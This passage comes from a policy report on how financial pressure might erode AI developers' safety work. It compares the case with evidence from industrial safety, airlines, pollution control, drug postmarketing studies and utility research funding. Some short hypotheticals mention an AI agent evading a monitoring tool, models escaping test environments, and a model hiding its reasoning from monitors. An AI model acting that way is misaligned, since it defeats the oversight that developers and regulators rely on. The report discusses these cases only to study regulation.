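| Records | A written programme, a yearly certification, reasons for dismissals | Whether to dismiss anyone |

The outside assessment was probably the main reason X rebuilt. One lawyer can write a programme description, but a company that expects its controls to be tested needs controls that work and people to run them.

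Assessors can also miss problems. The accounting firm PwC assessed Twitter under the 2011 order between 2017 and 2019, while the company was still using phone numbers that users had provided for security to target advertising. Twitter disclosed the practice in October 2019. The 2011 order required only a security programme, and the advertising use was mainly a privacy problem, which may be why the FTC added a privacy programme in 2022. Illinois's auditors could likewise miss a risk that a developer's framework left out.

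Privacy review also has more settled methods than AI safety work. X says it built its programme on recognised industry frameworks, and FTI could compare the company's controls with them. A newly hired privacy specialist already knows most of what the job requires. There is much less agreement about how to test whether a model would deceive its overseers, and experienced evaluators know things about models that no outsider has used. An AI developer would therefore find dismissed evaluators harder to replace than privacy staff, and an assessor would find it harder to judge whether the new team was as good.

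A gap in safety work could also do more harm at an AI developer. Six months passed between Twitter's layoffs and the start of the period for which X cites a clean assessment. A developer that releases a new model every two months would release three in that time.

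## Workplace and airline safety when companies run short of cash

Factories and airlines had legal safety duties long before AI developers did, and economists have studied what happened to safety when these companies ran short of money. Injuries and accidents generally rose, although the laws stayed in force. The increases were modest, and there was no clear increase at the largest airlines. Evidence from pollution control suggests that strict enforcement protects the work it covers, partly because companies cut work it doesn't cover instead.

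### Injuries at companies short of cash

In the United States, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) inspects workplaces and can penalise employers. In *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, Cohn and Wardlaw (2016) studied whether injuries rise despite this oversight when an employer runs short of cash. They matched 2002–2009 government injury records from 25,380 workplaces to the financial accounts of the 2,251 companies that owned them. The average workplace recorded about four injuries a year for every 100 employees.

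Cohn and Wardlaw compared each workplace with itself in other years and found that a one-standard-deviation increase in its parent company's debt relative to assets was followed by 5.6% more injuries the next year. But a spell of bad management could have raised both debt and injuries. Cohn and Wardlaw therefore also studied three events that changed companies' cash for reasons probably unrelated to safety, and compared the affected workplaces with similar unaffected ones.

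| Event | Companies affected | Injury rate, for a one-standard-deviation change in cash flow |
|---|---|---|
| Tax holiday, 2004 | Those with foreign profits, which they could bring home at a 5.25% tax rate instead of 35% | 8.7% lower |
| Credit crunch, 2007–08 | Those with a lot of debt falling due | 11.9% higher |
| Oil price rises, 2002–09 | Oil producers that also owned workplaces outside the oil business | 8.4% lower at those workplaces |

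These percentages describe the effect of a swing in yearly cash flow worth about 15% of a company's assets, so they are larger than the changes the events produced. In the credit crunch, companies with a lot of debt falling due lost cash worth perhaps 4.5% of their assets relative to the others, and their injury rate rose by about 3%.

The credit crunch is also the weakest of the three tests, because the affected workplaces were often in different industries from the comparison group and their injury rates had already been moving differently. The result mostly held when Cohn and Wardlaw matched the two groups on one characteristic at a time. The groups in the oil test are better matched, but it covers only 150 affected workplaces, owned by 19 companies. Since the tests have different flaws and found effects in the same direction, how much cash a company has probably affects its injury rate.

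Companies apparently let safety decline even though injuries were expensive. Cohn and Wardlaw estimate, very roughly, that each injury cost a company $99,000, partly because workers want higher pay for dangerous jobs. A company short of cash may turn down even a safety investment that would pay for itself, because skipping it saves money immediately and the resulting injuries happen later.

The companies did not necessarily break the law. An earlier study by Filer and Golbe, which Cohn and Wardlaw discuss, found fewer OSHA violations at companies with more debt. Its sample was small, and it did not track changes within each company over time. But Cohn and Wardlaw suggest that companies may cut safety in ways that make injuries more likely without violating any rules. For example, a factory could keep every guard on its machines but give new workers two days of training instead of five. Similarly,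 an AI developer could run every test in its framework but use less experienced staff.

Lenders can add to the pressure to cut costs. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) finds that safety also worsened after companies breached their loan terms, which gives creditors more influence over spending.

### Airline profits and accidents

Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, studied 35 US airlines between 1957 and 1986. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) extensively regulated safety in the industry. Rose compared each airline's accidents with its operating margin (profit before interest and tax as a share of revenue) in the previous year. Using the previous year's margin made it less likely that the cost of an accident explained the low profit. Rose also accounted for the number and length of flights, the greater risk of foreign and Alaskan routes, and the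 general improvement in air safety.

A profit margin 7.6 percentage points higher was associated with 7.4% fewer accidents. At the average accident rate of the early 1980s, that is 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42. The link was stronger when Rose compared each airline with its own long-run average, so it isn't simply due to some airlines having managers who are good at both profits and safety.

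Smaller airlines accounted for most of the effect. Among airlines with fewer than 75,000 departures a year, each extra percentage point of profit margin was associated with 2 to 3% fewer accidents. At the six largest, which included American, Delta and United, profit had no clear effect. This difference in the accident data could be due to chance, but it was much sharper in reports of less serious incidents from 1981 to 1986.

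Rose suggests that large airlines may find it easier to raise money, or that the FAA may hold them more tightly to its standards. The data cannot separate these explanations, and they have different implications for AI. The leading AI developers can also raise a lot of money, but a downturn could end that advantage for all of them at once. If safety at large airlines depended on close inspection, AI developers would need regulators who inspect them just as closely.

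Later research suggests that danger does not always rise steadily as money runs out. Madsen studied 133 US airlines between 1990 and 2007 and found that they were safest when their finances were either much better or much worse than in the recent past, according to Brigham Young University, which publicised the study. An accident became 7% less likely for every 10% that an airline's results were above or below its profit goal.

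*Earnings expectations and employee safety* (2016), by Judson Caskey and Naim Bugra Ozel, has a similar result for workplaces. Injury rates were higher at companies that met or narrowly beat stock analysts' profit forecasts than at companies that missed them or beat them comfortably. *Managers may compromise safety due to earnings expectations*, a trade-press article in ISHN, puts the difference at roughly 12%. The companies that met or narrowly beat their forecasts had raised workloads and made unusually large cuts to discretionary spending.

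Safety work at an AI developer may therefore be at risk well before a crisis. A profitable company that needs to save another 2% to reach its forecast could have a stronger reason to cut testing staff than a company that has already missed it by a wide margin.

### Why reported injuries can fall in a recession

National statistics seem to contradict the company studies, because reported workplace accidents usually fall in recessions. Work might really become safer, since people work fewer hours and employers hire fewer beginners. In *Are recessions good for workplace safety?*, Boone and van Ours (2006) argue instead that workers report fewer of their accidents. A worker with a strained back may fear that reporting it would put them among the first to be laid off, and losing a job is worse when unemployment is high.

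They tested this idea by looking separately at fatal accidents, which are very hard to hide. In data from 16 mostly wealthy countries, a 10% increase in the unemployment rate, for example from 5% to 5.5%, was associated with about 3% fewer reported non-fatal accidents. The number of fatal accidents did not change significantly. Working hours and employment growth did not explain the pattern.

*Recessions are bad for workplace safety* (Boone, van Ours and colleagues, 2011) examined the records of about 205,000 men in Austrian manufacturing. Workers who had reported an accident in the past year had a monthly risk of dismissal about 0.15 percentage points higher, compared with an average risk of 0.75%. Workers also reported fewer moderate accidents when their company was dismissing more people, though the drop was only about 2% for a one-standard-deviation increase in dismissals.

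The Austrian study found no statistically significant drop in severe accidents, which it defines as those leading to hospital treatment, disability or death. That fits the theory, but the estimated drop was proportionally about as large as for moderate accidents. With fewer than 4,000 severe accidents in the records, the estimate was too imprecise to distinguish from zero. The comparison of fatal and non-fatal accidents across countries is stronger evidence.

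Employers can also hide injuries. ISHN's *Recession blues* cites estimates from a 2008 congressional report that 33 to 69% of US workplace injuries go unreported. Employers keep the records themselves and may want to avoid an inspection. If struggling companies and their workers report a smaller share of injuries, Cohn and Wardlaw's results understate how much a shortage of cash harms safety.

### Incident reports during layoffs at an AI developer

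Suppose an engineer notices that an AI agent evaded a monitoring tool for ten minutes and did no harm. Her company is about to lay off a third of her department. If she reports the lapse, she may delay a launch that her managers need, or draw attention to her own mistake. If she doesn't, people outside her team may never learn of it, whereas a serious attack on another company would probably become known anyway, as the Hugging Face break-in did.

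A fall in incident reports during layoffs would therefore be poor evidence that models had become safer. Regulators would need to compare the reports with evidence that staff cannot easily withhold, such as automatic logs or incidents that outsiders discover. Automated monitoring helps because it flags suspicious behaviour whether or not anyone wants to report it, but a person may still have to decide whether the flagged behaviour counts as an incident.

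Missing reports can also lead to further cuts. In Boone and colleagues' model, an employer uses accident reports to decide where to spend money on prevention, so underreporting in a recession leads to too little prevention. At an AI developer, a record of near misses would be one of the best arguments for keeping the monitoring staff.

Boone and colleagues recommend stopping employers who make cuts from singling out workers who have reported accidents. Johnson, Schwab and Koval (2022) found that such protection can work, as injuries fell substantially after US states adopted a legal exception that forbade employers to dismiss workers for whistleblowing or claiming injury compensation. The spread of this exception explains 14% of the decline in fatal injury rates between 1979 and 1994. Statutory protections also improved safety, but only where employers faced strong enough penalties.

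California's SB 53 protects safety staff who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law, but the engineer's harmless ten-minute lapse may not count as either. A wider rule protecting good-faith reports of near misses would address the accidents that the Austrian workers were most clearly reluctant to report.

### Whether enforcement protects safety when cash is short

In Cohn and Wardlaw's study, debt had a larger effect on injuries than earlier studies had estimated for OSHA inspections that ended in a penalty. An ordinary inspection may therefore be too weak to offset financial pressure, although this compares results from separate studies.

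Xu and Kim (2022) provide more direct evidence in *Financial Constraints and Corporate Environmental Policies*, a study of toxic chemicals that US companies released into the environment. When outside events, including the 2004 tax holiday, improved companies' finances, they released less. Financial strain had a larger effect where enforcement and outside monitoring were weaker.

Xu and Kim put the average reduction at about 14% in their summary of the research. Small polluters reacted much more to a shortage of money than large ones, which the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) watches most closely. Companies also moved clean-up money to areas that failed national air-quality standards, where they faced closer monitoring and heavy penalties, and cleaned up less elsewhere.

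This resembles lock-in and squeezing out at the same company, and makes it more plausible that an AI developer would take money from alignment research to fund required tests. But a company can measure its chemical releases far more easily than the value of its research.

Other pressures can help. Caskey and Ozel found that the link between meeting profit forecasts and injuries was weaker where unions had a larger presence, where companies did more business with government, and where insurance premiums rose more with injury claims. Higher premiums may influence managers more than a fine that arrives years later. Governments that buy AI systems could make safety work a condition of their contracts.

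Hanna and Oliva (2010), in *The Impact of Inspections on Plant-Level Air Emissions*, found that US plants cut emissions by an average of 15% after an inspection, but responded less in industries where cutting emissions costs more. A shortage of cash might also weaken the response, although the study did not test this.

Profits seem to affect formal compliance less than they affect actual harm. Gray and Deily (1996) found that more enforcement led steel plants to comply better with air-pollution rules. Gray and Shadbegian (2005) note that that study found no significant effect of profitability on compliance, and that another found only a weak one. Filer and Golbe's result on debt and OSHA violations fits this pattern. An Illinois audit could therefore miss a decline in the quality of a developer's safety work.

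Regulators may also be more lenient with struggling companies. Deily and Gray (1991), in *Enforcement of pollution regulations in a declining industry*, found that the EPA took fewer actions against steel plants that were likely to close or were major local employers. Wang, Mamingi and colleagues (2003) describe an earlier study which found that Canadian regulators were more likely to inspect paper mills where unemployment was low. In the cost inequality, this leniency would lower the chance of a penalty just when saving money mattered most. Regulators may have good reasons for restraint, since steel plants that expected heavy enforcement were more likely to close.

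### Why AI failures are harder to count

A company with 10,000 employees and the average injury rate in Cohn and Wardlaw's data has about 413 injuries a year. A 10% increase adds 41, roughly twice the variation that chance would normally produce, so someone watching the figures might notice. But if a staff cut raised an AI developer's hypothetical chance of causing a catastrophe each year from 1% to 1.1%, nobody could detect the change by counting catastrophes.

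Rose had a milder version of this problem. An airline averaged one fatal accident every six years, and the results were inconclusive when Rose divided the 30 years of data into shorter periods. Earlier studies with smaller samples had found little connection between airlines' finances and their accidents. There are only a few frontier AI developers, with short histories, so several years without a catastrophe after a round of cuts would be weak evidence that the cuts were safe.

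Rose also used reports of lesser incidents, which were almost 30 times as common as accidents. AI regulators could count the times AI models escape from test environments or try and fail to evade monitoring. But Rose warns that safety-conscious airlines may report a higher share of their incidents. The largest airlines reported more incidents when they were more profitable, which may reflect better reporting rather than more dangerous flying. Likewise, an AI developer that reports many near misses could be safer than one that reports few.

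Injuries also cost an employer money fairly quickly, through lost working time and higher insurance premiums. But much of the harm from a catastrophic AI failure would fall on people outside the company, as it does with pollution. Xu and Kim cite an EPA estimate that every dollar companies cut from clean-up spending costs society $60.

Rare industrial disasters are a closer comparison to AI catastrophes than everyday injuries are. In 2005 an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 workers. Cohn and Wardlaw note that the US Chemical Safety Board blamed the explosion partly on a decision not to replace a worn valve, which was made under pressure to cut costs. After an AI catastrophe, investigators might find it much harder to establish whether a cancelled test or an unfinished research project would have prevented it.

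## Drug-safety studies and electricity research

In the United States, drug companies do some studies of medicines already on sale because the law requires them, and others because the companies promised to. The required studies fall behind more often, probably because many of them are harder. Six years after fiscal 2018, companies had completed only 35% of the studies required that year. Electricity companies did plenty of research while they could charge customers for it. They cut it sharply in the 1990s as competition approached, and cut long-term and shared projects most. California replaced some of the lost money with a charge on electricity bills, which lasted through a recession but paid for some odd research. Current AI laws require no alignment research, and proposals to make developers pay for it would run into problems that both industries have faced.

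### Required and promised drug studies

Trials before approval can miss rare side effects, so the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines in the United States, often wants more research once a drug is on sale. This research includes postmarketing requirements, which are studies that a statute or regulation requires the company to carry out, and postmarketing commitments, which the company agrees to in writing though no law requires them.

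The distinction between required and voluntary studies dates from a 2007 law. Before then, "commitment" covered both, according to *Postmarketing commitments for novel drugs and biologics*. The law let the FDA require studies of serious risks, including risks not yet identified. Other rules require studies in children, and trials to confirm the benefit of drugs that the FDA approved early under its accelerated approval procedure.

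Companies report on every open study at least once a year and give dates for the final protocol, the end of the study and the final report. If a company misses a date for a safety study required under the 2007 law and cannot show good cause, it is in violation and the FDA can take enforcement action. Being late with a commitment, which is a study the company promised but was not required to do, is not a violation.

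The FDA's *Report on the Performance of Drugs and Biologics Firms* gives the position in September 2024.

| | Requirements | Commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Open studies | 1,636 | 386 |
| Open studies off schedule | 30% | 20% |
| Set in fiscal 2018, since completed | 35% | 69% |
| Set in fiscal 2018, now delayed | 24% | 10% |
| Set in fiscal 2018, since released | 20% | 13% |

The FDA releases a company from a study that is no longer feasible or useful, or when the company has withdrawn the drug.

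Eglovitch (2026) reported the figures as good news in *FDA finds most postmarketing requirements, commitments progressing on schedule*. But more than half of the required studies that were on schedule (616 of 1,147) had not begun, because their start dates had not arrived. Companies also failed to send 13% of the yearly status reports due that year.

### Why the promised studies look better

Required studies and commitments involve different work, so comparing them doesn't show that a legal duty makes companies less reliable. Studies in children make up 252 of the 489 required studies that were off schedule, and companies often have to postpone these until they have safety results from adults. Without the children's studies, 23% of required studies were off schedule, close to the 20% for commitments. The FDA does not break down its completion figures in the same way, so they are harder to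 correct for this difference.

Companies can also refuse a commitment, so they probably agree to the easier ones. *Postmarketing commitments for novel drugs and biologics* found that only 15% of commitments for new drugs approved between 2009 and 2012 were clinical studies, and most of the rest concerned product quality. Before the 2007 law, when the term also covered required work, 74% were clinical studies. The law seems to have moved the demanding studies into the required group. This doesn't fully explain the gap in the table, since the FDA's figures already leave out manufacturing commitments.

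Independent researchers found similar delays among cancer drugs. *Approval of Cancer Drugs With Uncertain Therapeutic Value* looked at 17 US approvals that came with clinical follow-up obligations, and typically tracked them for seven and a half years. Companies met all the obligations on time for five approvals and late for eight, and still had work to do for the other four. In Europe, companies had finished the work for half the approvals, but on time for only one.

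Delays were shorter for drugs approved early on incomplete evidence. The median US delay was zero for these accelerated approvals and 17.5 months for ordinary ones, though the FDA counted a study as on time if it had released the company from having to complete it. In the FDA's own figures, about 17% of open studies for accelerated approvals were off schedule, compared with 25% of the safety studies required under the 2007 law. A company whose approval depends on a later trial has more to lose by neglecting it, and must also report its progress every six months. The numbers are small, but they fit the idea that a threat to sales protects required work better than a fine does.

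Less is known about how useful the required studies are. The FDA counts a requirement as fulfilled once it accepts the final report, even if the report doesn't settle what doctors most want to know. *Premarket Pivotal Trial End Points and Postmarketing Requirements for FDA Breakthrough Therapies* examined drugs approved on surrogate markers, which are measurements that stand in for a real benefit to patients. To find follow-up studies that would confirm the drugs worked, it excluded required studies that dealt only with safety, tolerability or how the body processes the drug. In 19 of the 237 cases it closed in fiscal 2024, the FDA replaced an unmet requirement with a revised one.

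None of these figures covers companies short of cash separately, so they cannot show how well companies comply with a requirement when money is tight. The FDA system does have an advantage over California's SB 53, because the FDA decides which studies a drug company must do, whereas an AI developer writes its own framework under SB 53. A drug company therefore cannot save money by rewriting the requirement. It can still stop selling the drug, and a company in financial trouble might do that.

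### How electricity companies paid for research

For most of the twentieth century, US electricity companies were monopolies in their areas, and state commissions set their prices. The commissions let companies recover research spending from customers and earn a fixed rate of return on approved projects. The companies also pooled money in the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which they founded in the early 1970s to do research for the whole industry.

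A 1992 federal law promoted competition in the wholesale power market, and states began planning to let customers choose their supplier. A company would then have to match its rivals' prices, and could no longer count on recovering what it spent on research.

Research spending fell before most of this competition arrived. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress, studied the decline in 1996. According to Fleishman's summary of its figures in *Electric Utilities Making Major Cuts in R&D Spending*, the companies' research spending fell by about a third, from $708 million in 1993 to $476 million in 1996. GAO's *Electric Utility Restructuring* (1998) reports that 38 of the 80 companies it contacted expected further cuts and two expected increases.

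In *Powering Progress*, Sanyal and Cohen (2009) later found a larger decline over a longer period. Using data from 1990 to 2000, they estimated that research spending fell by 78.6% after states restructured their electricity markets. Companies cut spending significantly at the very start of restructuring, or when they expected it. Spending recovered once the new rules became clear, then fell again when states passed the legislation.

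AI developers might also cut research before their revenue falls, if they expect less money from investors. A safety mandate that took effect only after revenue fell would then come too late to prevent those cuts.

### Which research fell most

Companies moved money from long-term and collaborative projects to private ones with a quick payoff. Research managers told the GAO that they now judged a project by whether it would soon help the company lower its prices. GAO's *Federal Research* (1996) adds that companies delayed, shrank or cancelled some projects. Fleishman lists advanced gas turbines, coal gasification and new fuel cells among the long-term work they were abandoning.

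A company that paid for shared research might have to charge more for electricity, while a rival that paid nothing could use the results. Members' contributions to EPRI fell from $424 million to $300 million between 1994 and 1996. Only 12 of the 80 companies left EPRI, but most of the others paid less.

Much alignment research has the same weakness, because a published method for detecting deception helps every developer. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* cites such spillovers and high upfront costs as reasons to suspect that companies do too little exploratory safety research. Insurers are unlikely to fund the missing research, since they have no reason to pay for speculative techniques that don't affect the products they insure.

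Sanyal (2007), in *The effect of deregulation on environmental research by electric utilities*, found that deregulation also reduced utilities' public-interest environmental research by 40%. The 1990 Clean Air Act amendments, which tightened pollution rules, reduced it too, although earlier studies had found that the same rules increased research on cutting emissions. This is some of the best evidence for the fear that mandates displace other research, because the law appears to have increased the research companies needed to comply and reduced the research they did not need. The findings don't prove that companies moved money from one to the other.

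It is less clear how much of the damage competition itself caused. An earlier version of the study, *Powering a Green Progress* (Sanyal 2004), found that deregulation reduced environmental research while effective competition increased it, for a net decline. If that is right, the bigger problem was losing the guarantee that customers would pay, a guarantee AI developers have never had.

A recommended spending target made little difference. In 1992 the national association of state utility regulators advised companies to spend 1% of their revenue on research. Fleishman reports that six of 112 investor-owned companies met the target in 1993, and that all six then made substantial cuts. The average in 1994 was 0.3%. The EU code's recital encouraging safety research is weaker still, because it sets no numerical target.

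Public money did not fill the gap either. The US Department of Energy's budget for electricity research fell by about 30% between 1995 and 1998 because Congress was trying to reduce federal spending. State programmes that the GAO reviewed shrank by 30% between 1993 and 1996, partly because they depended on contributions from the same electricity companies. Governments that hope to keep AI safety research funded in a downturn could likewise face pressure on their own budgets.

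### California's charge on electricity bills

California opened its electricity market to competition in 1996 and tried to protect research in the same law. Legislators wanted to guarantee money for activities that a competitive market might not support, according to the state utilities commission's *System Benefits Charge (or Public Goods Charge) Purpose and History*. Customers of investor-owned companies paid a small extra charge, and at least $62.5 million a year of this went to the Public Interest Energy Research programme. The California Energy Commission awarded the money as grants. A 2000 law added $24 million a year from gas customers.

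The charge partly replaced the companies' own research. Once it existed, the utilities commission stopped letting companies recover most research costs from customers, because doing so would have given those companies an unfair advantage over new competitors. The companies could still do research at their shareholders' expense.

The charge protected the programme's funding well in a downturn. In January 2011, after the worst recession in decades, the programme was still receiving the full $62.5 million from electricity customers, according to California's Legislative Analyst's Office (2011). The law fixed the sum in dollars, and no company could cut it to save money. However, 15 years of inflation had reduced what the money could buy. Electricity sales are also much steadier than AI revenue is likely to be.

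The Legislative Analyst's Office was less impressed with the results, because the programme had spent about $700 million and the energy commission had not shown that most of its projects produced tangible benefits for customers. The projects included research on restoring salmon habitat and on how climate change affects where birds live. To show that the programme paid off, the commission had credited it with all the savings from efficiency standards for buildings and appliances, including standards that dated from the 1970s. The programme did help bring some products to market, including roofs that stay cooler in the sun.

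The Legislative Analyst's Office recommended that the state continue to support energy research, with a narrower focus and regular evaluation. The legislature instead let the charge expire at the start of 2012. The utilities commission had already prepared a replacement, the Electric Program Investment Charge. California Energy Markets (2012) reported that the new charge was to collect $162 million a year from 2013 to 2020, though this also paid for demonstrations and for helping new technologies into the market.

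The energy commission, whose choices had drawn the criticism, kept control of 80% of the new money, and the electricity companies administered the rest. One of them, Southern California Edison, challenged the charge in a case that reached the California Court of Appeal (2014).

### Three ways to make developers pay for safety research

A law could require a particular study, collect a levy for research, or set a minimum that each developer must spend.

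A required study could follow the FDA's approach. Suppose a developer wants to sell a new flagship model, and the regulator is unsure whether the model can hide its reasoning from the company's monitors. The regulator could allow the sale on condition that the developer submits a research plan by March, finishes the experiments by September and reports the results by December. Officials would only need to check whether the developer had submitted the report and answered the question, without having to judge whether the research budget was "appropriate".

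A duty to finish a study by a set date would suit applied research best, because nobody can promise a mathematical theory of how models form goals on schedule. AI models also go out of date much faster than medicines, so a developer could retire the model before the study was due. The regulator would also need to attach the duty to the company or its next model.

A levy would work more like California's charge, with developers or their customers paying into a fund that an independent body awards as grants. It could support alignment theory and other research that no single product needs. Gan notes that the economist Charles Jones has asked whether a tax on GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models, should pay for safety research. In *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, Faivre and Cen (2026) argue that an AI tax could steadily fund government oversight. They point out that the US Congress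 can pass tax laws by a simple majority, while a minority of senators can block most other bills.

Recent American tax proposals would mostly spend the money on things other than AI safety. Senator Mark Kelly's AI Horizon Fund would use taxes on technology companies to deal with job losses (Roll Call, *Tech taxes would drive Kelly’s labor-focused ‘AI Horizon Fund’*, 2026). Another bill would tax tokens, the pieces of text that models process, and spend the revenue on housing, infrastructure, child care and elder care (Osmonbekov, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*, 2026).

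A spending floor would leave the money inside the company. Gan cites a 2024 proposal by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues to spend at least a third of AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. The most detailed plan is in *How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. The plan would require developers to spend a minimum share of their computing power on safety research and publish the results, or donate that computing power to outside nonprofits. The share might begin at about 5% and rise to 25%.

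The AI Futures Project mainly wants to slow the development of dangerous models, so it did not design this floor for a downturn. It also considers limiting the risk each company may create, but admits that such a limit might give developers too little reason to do long-term safety research, a problem that a floor could help with.

The designs would have different effects in a downturn. Suppose a developer has $20 billion in revenue and spends $10 billion on research and development. Its revenue then falls by 40%, and it halves its research and development budget.

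| Invented rule | Before the downturn | After |
|---|---|---|
| One required study costing $30 million a year | $30 million | $30 million, while the duty lasts |
| Levy of 1% of revenue | $200 million | $120 million |
| Levy fixed at $200 million | $200 million | $200 million |
| Floor of 5% of research and development | $500 million | $250 million |

The floor would let the company cut safety research in line with its other research, but no further. The fixed levy would not shrink at all, but it would take a larger share of the company's revenue when revenue fell. Regulators might then be tempted to allow discounts. According to the GAO, the natural gas industry's research institute had this problem in the 1990s, because pipeline companies could pay it less when competition forced them to lower their own prices.

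A legal minimum for safety spending, set slightly below what developers already spend, would cost them almost nothing in good years. It would constrain them only when they tried to cut that spending.

The AI Futures Project's floor covers computing power but not salaries, which is a weakness in a downturn. A developer could dismiss most of its safety researchers, let AI agents run a few very large experiments, and still use the required share of its chips.

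Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, propose that the government give companies incentives to move people and computing power towards safer uses, including safety research, if the automation of AI research passes a threshold for severe risk. They also want Congress to give the US government's AI testing centre at least $84 million a year. The incentives would do little for safety research if a downturn came before the threshold was passed.

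### Relabelled spending

A company required to spend a set amount on safety could comply by changing what it calls safety. Training on human feedback, which also has commercial value, would be easy to include. Suppose a developer spends $100 million on such training and $50 million on interpretability and alignment theory. If the law required $100 million of safety research and counted all of this work, the developer could end its interpretability and alignment theory programmes and still comply.

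Inspectors would find this hard to prevent, partly because some research improves safety and also makes models more capable. Gan notes that cloud providers can tell whether customers are training a model or running one, but that it is much harder to tell safety research from capability research.

Under the AI Futures Project's plan, a developer would have to publish the results and nearly all the code from its required safety computing. If it used this computing power to improve its products, it would pay the full cost but share the benefit with every competitor. Auditors with extensive access to the company would check that it had published the work and would approve exceptions.

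Requiring publication is a clever way to deal with work that only benefits the company's products, but developers would keep their newest code out of any experiment they had to publish, so they might learn less about their best models. The requirement also does less to stop a company from counting commercially useful work it would have published anyway. The AI Futures Project therefore suggests starting with a share so low that it would do little harm even if companies spent all of it on making models more capable.

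Relabelling also affects the downside of a fixed commitment. In Gan's model, committing a constant share to safety has little downside, even before anyone knows which methods will work, as long as safety research does not also speed up the development of more capable models.

### Choosing the research

Developers can spend honestly on safety and still choose the wrong projects. Gan's related paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), stresses that nobody knows how productive safety research is. A law can guarantee that developers spend money or computing power on safety, but not that the spending makes them safer.

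California's experience suggests that defining eligible research broadly makes spending more likely to drift from its purpose. If an AI levy paid for anything related to "responsible AI", much of the money could fund work with little connection to severe risks. But a strict test of usefulness might exclude alignment theory. The Legislative Analyst's Office wanted tangible benefits for electricity customers, and an auditor who applied a similar test to AI research might consider alignment theory as irrelevant as bird habitats. The GAO found that research can take many years to produce results and that no single measure captures its value.

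Who chooses the research projects also matters. The Legislative Analyst's Office thought that electricity companies would select more cost-effective projects than the energy commission because the companies had to watch their costs. As one option, it suggested a council of state agencies and companies that would approve broad research plans, while each company chose its own projects. AI developers know their models better than any agency does, but they also have a stronger motive to favour research that helps them sell products. A mixed council might be a reasonable compromise if its outside members could reject a developer's plan.

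Long applications and uncertainty over who would own the results discouraged some researchers from applying to California's public programme. If an AI safety fund took a year to award a grant, the models due to be studied could already be out of date.

### The cost to smaller companies

A required study costs about the same whatever the company's size. The $30 million study in the earlier example would cost the large developer 0.15% of its revenue, but it would cost a developer with $600 million in revenue 5%. The state laws' strictest duties already apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, and a research duty could use a higher threshold.

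Percentage floors and levies are smaller for smaller companies, but the paperwork does not shrink as much. Faivre and Cen think taxes are easier for small companies to handle than other AI rules, because every company already files tax returns and would often not need new compliance staff. The choice of what to tax still matters, because a start-up with a very large model and few customers would owe little under a levy on revenue but much more under one on chips or computing power.

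A small developer may also have too few safety researchers to use its required share well. The AI Futures Project's option of donating computing power would help, because outside researchers could use it, but they might learn little about the developer's own models without access to them.

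## Whether the laws and their regulators would last

The EU and state safety laws all survived 2026, but members of Congress and Anthropic drafted federal bills that would override the state ones. None has passed. The EU has moved to delay other parts of the AI Act, but not the duties of developers of general-purpose AI. A downturn would give opponents of these laws a better argument, although they pushed hard against them in 2025 and 2026, when there was no downturn. Outright repeal is probably less likely than higher thresholds, rules that are never written and weaker regulators, which is how the United States loosened its banking rules after the 2008 financial crisis.

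### Federal attempts to override the state laws

In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. Bullock (2026) writes in *Congress Should Do Something*, an analysis from the research organisation LawAI, that it would have replaced those laws with "essentially nothing". The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from a larger bill, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*. By November, Republican lawmakers were circulating new wording, Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*.

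President Trump's executive order of December 2025 created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and outlined limits on federal funding for states with "onerous" ones, according to CSIS. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the task force has to persuade judges, and a state can keep its law if it forgoes the money. California's SB 53 remained in force throughout 2026, and the New York and Illinois laws are still due to take effect in January 2027.

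The administration became more worried about AI in April 2026, when Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, a model that could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities by itself. According to CSIS, the White House briefly considered requiring a review before release, but in June it set up only a voluntary scheme. On 12 June it used export controls to bar foreigners from Anthropic's most capable models. Bullock writes that in practice this forced the company to withdraw public access to one of them, Fable 5.

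Developers know that the US government can cut off sales of a model it considers dangerous, even though SB 53 gives California no such power. This gives them a reason to keep testing models for hacking skills when they are cutting costs. But the threat depends on the judgement of whoever is in office, and no published standard specifies which tests would satisfy those officials.

### What the federal bills would do

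Four proposals from 2026 would override state duties and put something in their place.

| Proposal | State laws it would override | What it would create |
|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act, House draft, June | Those "specifically regulating" the development of AI models, for three years | Published frameworks, incident reports, audits by licensed auditors |
| FRONTIER Act, House bill, July | Those on catastrophic risk from frontier models | Risk frameworks, incident reports, audits by licensed auditors, emergency orders restricting a model |
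| Senate draft, September | State AI laws | A duty of care, and a power to block unsafe models |
| Anthropic's draft, October | Those on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting | Checks by evaluators who certify themselves, and court orders blocking a model |

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, wrote the June draft and developed it into the FRONTIER Act. They introduced the bill on 23 July, and it went to two committees, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Targeted News Service reported that Trahan published a summary of an updated version on 19 November and that the full text would follow. The Senate proposal is a draft by negotiators, described in Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

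The June draft would fix the main weakness of SB 53, which is that developers write their own standard. The Commerce Department could set a minimum quality for frameworks, and auditors would judge whether a company's precautions were adequate as well as whether it had kept its promises. A developer could then no longer prepare for a cut simply by amending its framework. Fines would reach $1 million a day, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's comparison, *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The hypothetical testing group described earlier fell $20 million a year short of paying for itself. With a 30% chance of detection and the maximum fine, the expected penalty for closing the group would exceed a year's savings once the violation lasted 67 days.

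That calculation assumes that closing the group would be a violation, which is uncertain. Bullock points out that the government could penalise a developer for withholding records or failing to hire an auditor, but that the draft does not clearly require the developer to act on the auditor's recommendations. A company short of money might pay for the audit and ignore the recommendations.

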